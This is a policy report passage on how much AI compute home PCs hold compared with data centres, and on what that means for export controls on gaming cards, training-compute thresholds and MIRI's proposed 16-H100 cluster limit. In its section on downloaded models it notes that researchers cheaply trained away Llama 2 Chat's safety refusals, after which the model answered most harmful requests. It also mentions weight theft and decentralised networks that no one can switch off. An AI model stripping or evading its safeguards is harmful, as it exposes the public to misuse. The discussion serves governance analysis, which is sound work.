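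Epoch AI uses Folding@home's peak and the Bitcoin network to estimate how far decentralised runs could grow. It concludes that they could become 50 to 5,000 times larger and that the present growth could last three to six years. These estimates are inconsistent, because at the present rate of 20-fold a year, a 50-fold increase takes little more than one year and a 5,000-fold increase takes less than three. Either growth slows to about fourfold a year or it stops sooner than Epoch AI suggests, and both possibilities make a catch-up less likely.

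The Folding@home comparison is also rough. Epoch AI calculates that the project's peak speed, sustained for 100 days, would be enough for a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, similar to GPT-4's. The calculation uses the x86 figure, so the actual number of operations would be about half that, but the same GPUs might do 16-bit AI arithmetic faster than they ran protein simulations. The least realistic assumption is that participation would stay at its peak for 100 days, since the number of volunteers began to fall within weeks.

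### What payment changes

Bitcoin, which offers money, gathered far more hardware than Folding@home, which offered points and a good cause. Bitcoin miners compete to find a number that gives a small enough result when put through a fixed calculation, and the winner receives new coins. Epoch AI values the network's machines and buildings at about $30 billion, roughly enough to build a one-gigawatt AI data centre.

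Almost none of this hardware is in home PCs, although the network started there. People mined bitcoins on ordinary processors in 2009 and on gaming cards from 2010. Specialised chips arrived in 2013, and mining moved to warehouses near cheap electricity. A good gaming card of 2010 made about 400 million guesses per second and drew around 200 watts. The modern machines in Epoch AI's estimate use about 30,000 times less energy per guess.

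Competition pushed home PCs out of mining. The network issues the same number of coins however many machines take part, so each new machine reduces what the others earn, and the miners with the highest electricity cost per guess lose money first. Households with gaming cards were among them, because their chips used more electricity per guess and their electricity rates were higher.

Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, is a more encouraging precedent for PCs. Until it ended mining in September 2022, its mining calculation depended heavily on memory bandwidth, so gaming cards could compete with specialised chips. At its peak the network made about 10¹⁵ guesses per second, equivalent to around 17 million RTX 3070s, or 1.4 million H100e. That is about 40 times as many GPUs as Folding@home had in March 2020, and about 3% of today's data-centre capacity. Many of the cards were in commercial mining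 farms, so homes contributed less than these totals. Still, Ethereum shows that people will run millions of gaming cards for payment when the cards are nearly as efficient as the alternatives.

Paying for AI work is more complicated than paying for the guesses that secure a cryptocurrency. A cryptocurrency network can check a guess almost instantly, can accept it from anyone and never runs out of work. An AI network needs customers who are willing to have their work run on strangers' machines, and payment gives those strangers a reason to substitute a cheaper model. BOINC already has to guard against people who fake results to earn points that have no cash value.

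Whether an owner would make money depends on batching, or processing several requests at once. A PC that serves one request at a time would earn less than its electricity costs. With 16 requests at once, an RTX 5060 Ti running a 14-billion-parameter model could generate about 14 million tokens in an eight-hour night. At the cloud price of 12 cents per million, the owner would earn $1.66 and pay 34 cents for electricity. These figures assume constant demand and exclude the network's fee.

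That margin could disappear quickly, because the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling at least fivefold a year. Some of the fall comes from smaller models and better software, which would lower the PC's costs too. If all of it came from more efficient data centres, one year would cut the night's earnings to 33 cents, one cent less than the electricity costs.

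## What the PC share means for compute governance

Governments can regulate AI through its chips by tracking who owns them, restricting who may buy them, or making developers report large training runs. Most such rules, in force or proposed, apply to data centres and not home computers. The evidence on PCs supports that choice for training the most capable models and for running them for millions of users. It supports the choice less well when the concern is the harm a single person could do with a downloaded model.

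### The case for regulating data centres

The standard argument for governing AI through compute comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024). Making an AI model takes data, algorithms and chips. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models almost for free, but not chips. Sastry and colleagues identify four properties that make chips easier to govern, and PCs have only some of them.

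Large clusters are detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of chips and as much electricity as a town. A gaming PC running a model is harder to detect because it draws about as much power as it does during a game, and even the total number of gaming cards in the world is uncertain by tens of millions.

Chips are excludable, meaning a government or seller can keep them from a particular buyer. This control applies to unsold gaming cards, but not to the roughly 150 million that people already own.

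Computing power is also quantifiable, because a regulator can multiply the number of chips by their rated speed. The same calculation works for PCs, but a regulator would learn little from it about how owners use their machines.

Finally, very few companies can make advanced chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, NVIDIA designed over 90% of data-centre GPUs, TSMC in Taiwan manufactured most of the best AI chips, and ASML in the Netherlands was the only supplier of the lithography machines TSMC depends on. TSMC also makes NVIDIA's recent gaming chips, so governments could in principle control new gaming cards at the factory. Controlling the cards after they leave the factory is harder because they go to millions of buyers instead of a few dozen.

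The argument also assumes that a small number of sites hold most of the capacity, but capacity is more concentrated by owner than by site. At the end of 2025, the large data centres that Epoch AI tracks individually held about a quarter of the AI compute sold, while five companies owned 71% of it. Rules based on ownership will therefore cover more compute than rules that apply only to the largest data centres.

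Strong evidence supports the remaining premise, that nobody can easily pool PCs for frontier work. Volunteer networks have never gathered even 0.1% of today's data-centre capacity, home connections are slow, and most decentralised training has used professional servers. Sastry and colleagues advise regulators to exclude consumer hardware as far as possible. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the advanced chips produced in 2022, so rules limited to those chips would leave nearly all computer owners unaffected.

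### How much capacity a 10% share would be

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the danger from old data-centre chips depends on the absolute number left unmonitored, whatever their proportion of the total. They are responding to the view that new chips will outnumber old ones so quickly that governments needn't find the old ones. The same reasoning applies to PCs, so their share of the risk may not be small even if their share of the world's compute is.

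If PCs provided 10% of the world's AI compute, less than half the central estimate of 24%, they would have about 4.4 million H100e, compared with 40 million in data centres. That is about 15 times the capacity of the largest data centres in December 2025, which Epoch AI put at 300,000 H100e, and three times Epoch AI's later estimate for Colossus 2. It equals more than 70 million RTX 4060 cards, each of which can run a small language model by itself.

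Scher and colleagues want to ban training runs larger than 10²⁴ operations. Just 1% of the 4.4 million H100e in home computers could perform that many in a day or two if somebody could link the machines as tightly as a data centre links its chips. Nobody can, so the total greatly overstates the danger from training.

For misuse that needs only one machine, however, neither the ability to link PCs nor their share of compute matters. On the central assumptions, PCs fall from 24% of the world's AI compute to about 7% over the two years to autumn 2028, but only because data centres grow faster. The PCs' total capacity grows by more than half in that time, so their falling share is not evidence that fewer people can run a dangerous model at home.

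Some capable models need little computing power even to train. Sastry and colleagues cite AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human expert. Training it took fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed, and running it a handful of times can produce a useful result. Sastry and colleagues worry that a similar model trained on biological data could help someone identify new pathogens, and they concede that compute governance can't reliably reach the hardware needed to run a few copies of such a model.

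This objection has two limits. First, the models that fit on a good gaming card trail the frontier by roughly 8 to 12 months on test questions, and by more on long tasks, so dangerous abilities will probably appear in data centres first. Second, anyone can run one copy of a model on a rented GPU for a few dollars an hour, so removing all gaming cards from homes would not prevent this kind of misuse, although a cloud company can at least close a customer's account.

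### Why safeguards don't reach a downloaded model

A company that runs a model on its own servers can train it to refuse dangerous requests and run separate programs that check prompts and answers. It can also keep records, look for patterns across weeks of conversations, and ban the accounts of people who misuse the service. If somebody finds a way around these safeguards, the company can fix the problem for all users the same day.

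Almost all of this depends on the developer's servers. When someone downloads the weights and runs them at home, the developer doesn't see the prompts and has no account to ban. If the developer later finds a flaw, it can publish a safer version, but it can't delete the old one from people's drives.

The only safeguards that come with a downloaded model are its trained refusals, and these are easy to remove. Sastry and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers spent $200 and used one GPU to train away the safety behaviour of Meta's Llama 2 Chat. The altered model answered the vast majority of harmful requests. At $2 an hour, $200 rents an H100 for 100 hours, enough for about 10²⁰ operations. That is about a hundredth of the smallest run that Scher and colleagues would monitor, so no practical compute threshold would catch it.

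The last dependable chance to prevent misuse of an open-weight model is therefore before its release. The developer can test what the model can do with its refusals removed, withhold dangerous material from its training data, or decide not to publish the weights. Compute governance still helps here because few organisations can train a leading model, and rules on large training runs would let a regulator identify them before they decide whether to publish.

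Model weights can also get out through theft, and Sastry and colleagues expect criminals and hostile states to try. PCs are of little use to thieves for now because the largest models don't fit on them, although smaller models trained to imitate a stolen one would fit.

Withholding weights also has drawbacks. People use local models to keep medical or legal questions private, and researchers need weights to study how models work. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, add that widely shared models could prevent a few companies from gaining too much power. They favour judging a release by its "marginal risk", meaning how much easier it makes causing harm than it already is. By that measure, releasing a model adds little danger if it is no more capable than existing open ones, but could add a lot if it is the first with a new dangerous ability.

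US export law now restricts model weights less than it briefly did. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not on published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

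### Export controls on gaming cards

Export controls are the main rules that already apply to consumer GPUs. Since November 2023, the United States has restricted exports to China of cards at least as powerful as the RTX 4090, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge*. The controls are based on a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is its dense operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. For gaming chips, they start at a TPP of 4,800. An RTX 5090 performs 838 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 838 × 8, or about 6,700, compared with about 15,800 for an H100.

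NVIDIA responded by making slower cards for China. According to SlashGear's *Why The RTX 5090 Gaming GPU Is Banned In China*, the company cut the advertised speed from 3,352 TOPS to 2,375 for the RTX 5090D. Those figures assume 4-bit numbers and sparsity, so the new TPP is 2,375 ÷ 2 × 4 = 4,750, just under the limit. The United States then also limited memory bandwidth to 1.4 TB per second. NVIDIA's next version, the RTX 5090D V2, has 24 GB of memory instead of 32 GB and a bandwidth of 1.34 TB per second.

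In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of more powerful chips, provided they have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The RTX 5090 is well under both limits, so an exporter could apply for a licence. But the conditions suit sales to data centres much better than sales to gamers. An independent American laboratory has to test the chips, for instance, and the buyer has to screen anyone who uses them remotely.

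News reports conflict on the RTX 5090's legal status in late 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs* lists it among chips that comply with US controls, while the same outlet's article on Micro Center treats it as a card that exporters can't send to China. In October 2026 an NVIDIA spokesman complained that the controls still cover gaming products from nearly half a decade ago, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500*. The standard RTX 5090 therefore probably still needs a licence, and only the slower versions are exempt.

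China may have added its own barrier. Its customs service put the RTX 5090D V2 on a list of banned goods in May 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*. Colorful, a Chinese graphics card maker, denies that there was ever a ban (Mujtaba, 2026, *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2*).

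The newest American rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to The Business Times' *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls*. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced GPUs to any overseas data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. Twelve million TPP is the capacity of about 760 H100s or 1,800 RTX 5090s. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced GPUs to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Legal 500 does not discuss how the rule treats individual gaming cards.

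These controls matter because companies buy gaming and workstation cards for data centres, and have little to do with home computing. Chinese companies bought more than a million such cards in a year, according to a Financial Times report cited by Tom's Hardware. If each card were as fast as an RTX 5090, a million would provide about 420,000 H100e. That is only 1% of the world's data-centre capacity, but about two-fifths of what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. Gaming cards evidently matter more to compute governance in data centres than in homes, and a rule that exempted all consumer chips would fail to cover the ones in data centres.

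No American law stops a US resident from owning an RTX 5090, but some shops have begun to question buyers. Micro Center, a US retailer, made one customer show photo ID, say where the card would be installed, and promise that it wouldn't leave the country. The form it used doesn't include the card's serial number, so the customer gives up some privacy for a record that would do little to help the government trace a smuggled card.

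### Training-compute thresholds

Other rules apply to training runs above a certain size. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also used 10²⁶, with a threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

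No PC comes near the general thresholds. At 16-bit precision and 40% of its peak speed, an RTX 5090 would need about 3,800 years to perform 10²⁵ operations. One card would reach the lower biological threshold in 38 years, and 38 cards would reach it in about a year. But all these thresholds count only the operations used to train a model, so someone who only runs a downloaded model never triggers them, however much they use it.

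Dean Ball, a policy writer who later advised the White House on AI, thinks thresholds of this kind go out of date quickly. In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (Hyperdimensional, 2024), he argues that a fixed threshold covers more and more small companies as computing gets cheaper. If regulators raise it to spare those companies, they miss smaller models that have become as capable as the old large ones. He gives the example of GPT-4, which some 8-billion-parameter models matched on key benchmarks within 18 months.

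The example matters for PCs because an 8-billion-parameter model fits on a common gaming card. But a model that matches GPT-4 on benchmarks may still be worse at other tasks. Ball also accepts that thresholds are a reasonable way to identify the few companies at the frontier. His criticism is strongest against using a threshold as a permanent definition of a dangerous model.

### A limit of 16 H100s

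The proposal by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), goes much further than any existing law. MIRI believes that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. The draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models above 10²³. It would require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²².

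To enforce this, countries would have to register every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s and move it to a facility that inspectors can visit. The limits are a TPP of 253,184 and 1,280 GB of accelerator memory. By comparison, Biden's executive order asked companies to report clusters with about the capacity of 50,000 H100s.

The table converts MIRI's limits into PCs. A group of machines has to register if it exceeds either one.

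| Machine | Number that exceeds the computing limit | Number that exceeds the memory limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming PC with an RTX 5090 (32 GB) | 38 | 41 |
| Gaming PC with an RTX 5060 Ti (16 GB) | 167 | 81 |
| Gaming PC with an RTX 4060 (8 GB) | 264 | 161 |
| Laptop with a 40-TOPS NPU (16 GB, shared) | 792 | 81 |
| Mac Studio (512 GB, shared) | Hundreds | 3 |

No ordinary household owns 38 top gaming PCs. Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, because hobbyists would be unlikely to cross it by accident. The cheapest RTX 5090s on sale in October 2026 cost $7,199, according to Tom's Hardware, so 38 would cost about $274,000, not including the rest of the PCs.

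The memory limit causes more trouble because a limit this low on clusters can cover ordinary computers. The draft counts NPUs as AI chips and treats chips in the same place as a cluster. If a laptop's shared memory counts as accelerator memory, an office with 81 new laptops would have to register, as would a video studio with three of the highest-memory Macs. An internet café with 161 mid-range gaming PCs would exceed the limit under any interpretation of the draft. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses that need more study, and a final version would presumably exempt such places.

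The limit restricts training as MIRI intends. At 40% of peak speed, 37 RTX 5090s working together would take about five weeks to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations, and ten years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. It does much less to restrict running models, since any single machine in the table can run a model that has already been trained. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and want a treaty before anyone trains a model that is dangerous merely to run, because controlling its use would require far more invasive measures.

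### Whether decentralised training weakens the rules

Thresholds and registration are easiest to enforce if large training runs need large clusters. Kryś and colleagues distinguish two ways this could change. In distributed training, as they use the term, one company spreads a run over several of its own data centres. In decentralised training, many contributors supply the hardware and no central organisation controls it.

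Leading companies already use distributed training, but it is the easier of the two to regulate. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, the compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz say fears about it are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even across several sites. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies know which customers rent large amounts of computing. The article adds that reinforcement learning might change this, because it needs less communication between machines.

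Decentralised training is harder to regulate because the network may have no central operator. Kryś and colleagues warn that such a network would have no off switch, which governments might want if a model turned out to be dangerous. But they don't expect decentralised networks to overtake the largest companies, which have far more chips and can adopt any useful technique themselves. They estimate that the leading start-ups in decentralised training had raised about $145 million by mid-2025, a tiny fraction of what the AI industry invests in a year.

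Kryś and colleagues also defend export controls, arguing that better communication between distant machines changes where people can train a model but doesn't reduce the number of chips they need. Running a model for many users also takes many chips, so even an open-weight model depends on data centres for use at scale. A criminal with one PC can ask a downloaded model for advice, but can't run 10,000 copies of it as hacking agents.

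Compute governance needs a better estimate of how much computing consumer GPUs could contribute to a decentralised training run. At the 0.1% participation rate that volunteer computing achieved in 2006, the world's gaming cards would provide the equivalent of about 9,000 H100s, or 3% of the capacity of the largest data centre of late 2025. Payment could attract many more owners, as it did for Ethereum mining. The assumption that nobody can pool PCs for frontier work therefore depends partly on nobody paying owners enough to take part.

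Epoch AI also doubts that decentralised projects will catch up with the frontier this decade, but it points out that rules relying on large data centres would still miss any model small enough for these projects to train. Covenant AI's 72-billion-parameter model took about 5 × 10²³ operations, which is above MIRI's monitoring threshold and a twentieth of the EU's. If the largest decentralised runs keep growing 20-fold a year, one could cross the EU threshold in 2027. Its contributors would probably still use data-centre GPUs, which a chip registry could cover.

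Researchers have also studied deliberate evasion, and Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, recommends countermeasures such as chip tracking and whistleblowing.

### Better algorithms and the monitoring of home computers

Progress in algorithms is a greater long-term threat to compute governance than pooled PCs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. A limit on unregistered clusters would have to fall at the same rate to stay equally strict. A limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to 5.3 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three. A single RTX 5090 would exceed the limit during the fourth year, and a single RTX 4060 after about five.

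This explains the most controversial part of the treaty, a ban on some AI research. Scher and colleagues argue that without a ban, monitoring data centres would eventually not be enough. They doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and consider it morally undesirable even if they could. Gaming PCs will not necessarily be dangerous in five years. Nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and MIRI set its limit low to leave a margin for error.

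Heim described compute governance as a temporary measure in a 2023 interview, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*. According to the interview's summary, it has a decade or two before people can train dangerous models on home computers. This is much longer than five years because the starting point is different. The largest training runs of 2025 took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 190,000 times what an RTX 5090 can do in a year. At a threefold improvement each year, closing that gap takes 11 years, or somewhat less if gaming cards get faster.

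By the time an ability spreads to PCs, the leading companies will have moved on to more capable models. Sastry and colleagues stress that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for any fixed level of ability, while the most capable models of the day still need the most computing. Rules on data centres can therefore keep covering new abilities when they first appear, even after older ones have spread to PCs. How much this helps depends on whether defences are ready before dangerous abilities reach PCs, because a model that can design a pathogen remains dangerous even after a better one exists.

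Monitoring home computers would be a drastic response, because a program that could recognise forbidden AI work would need to see much of what the machine was doing, and people use their PCs for banking, medical questions, private messages and political organising. The program would also make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one gaming PC in 10,000 each year, the authorities would have 15,000 innocent owners to investigate. Determined offenders could evade it by using an older card or disconnecting the machine from the internet, so most of the people monitored would be doing no forbidden work.

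Building controls into the chips would avoid some of this surveillance but create other dangers. Sastry and colleagues discuss hardware that stops working without a valid licence, and warn that attackers could take over the mechanism and use it to disable computers. They would consider such hardware only for extreme risks, and think any limits on linking chips together should leave consumer uses unaffected.

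Their alternative is to use data centres, which governments can oversee, to develop vaccines, find and repair software flaws, and test defences before dangerous AI abilities spread to home computers, which governments can't oversee. Heim and the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, also discuss defensive AI systems that would watch for attacks and respond faster than people could follow. According to the interview's summary, both think this may be the best option available, but find it more terrifying than reassuring.
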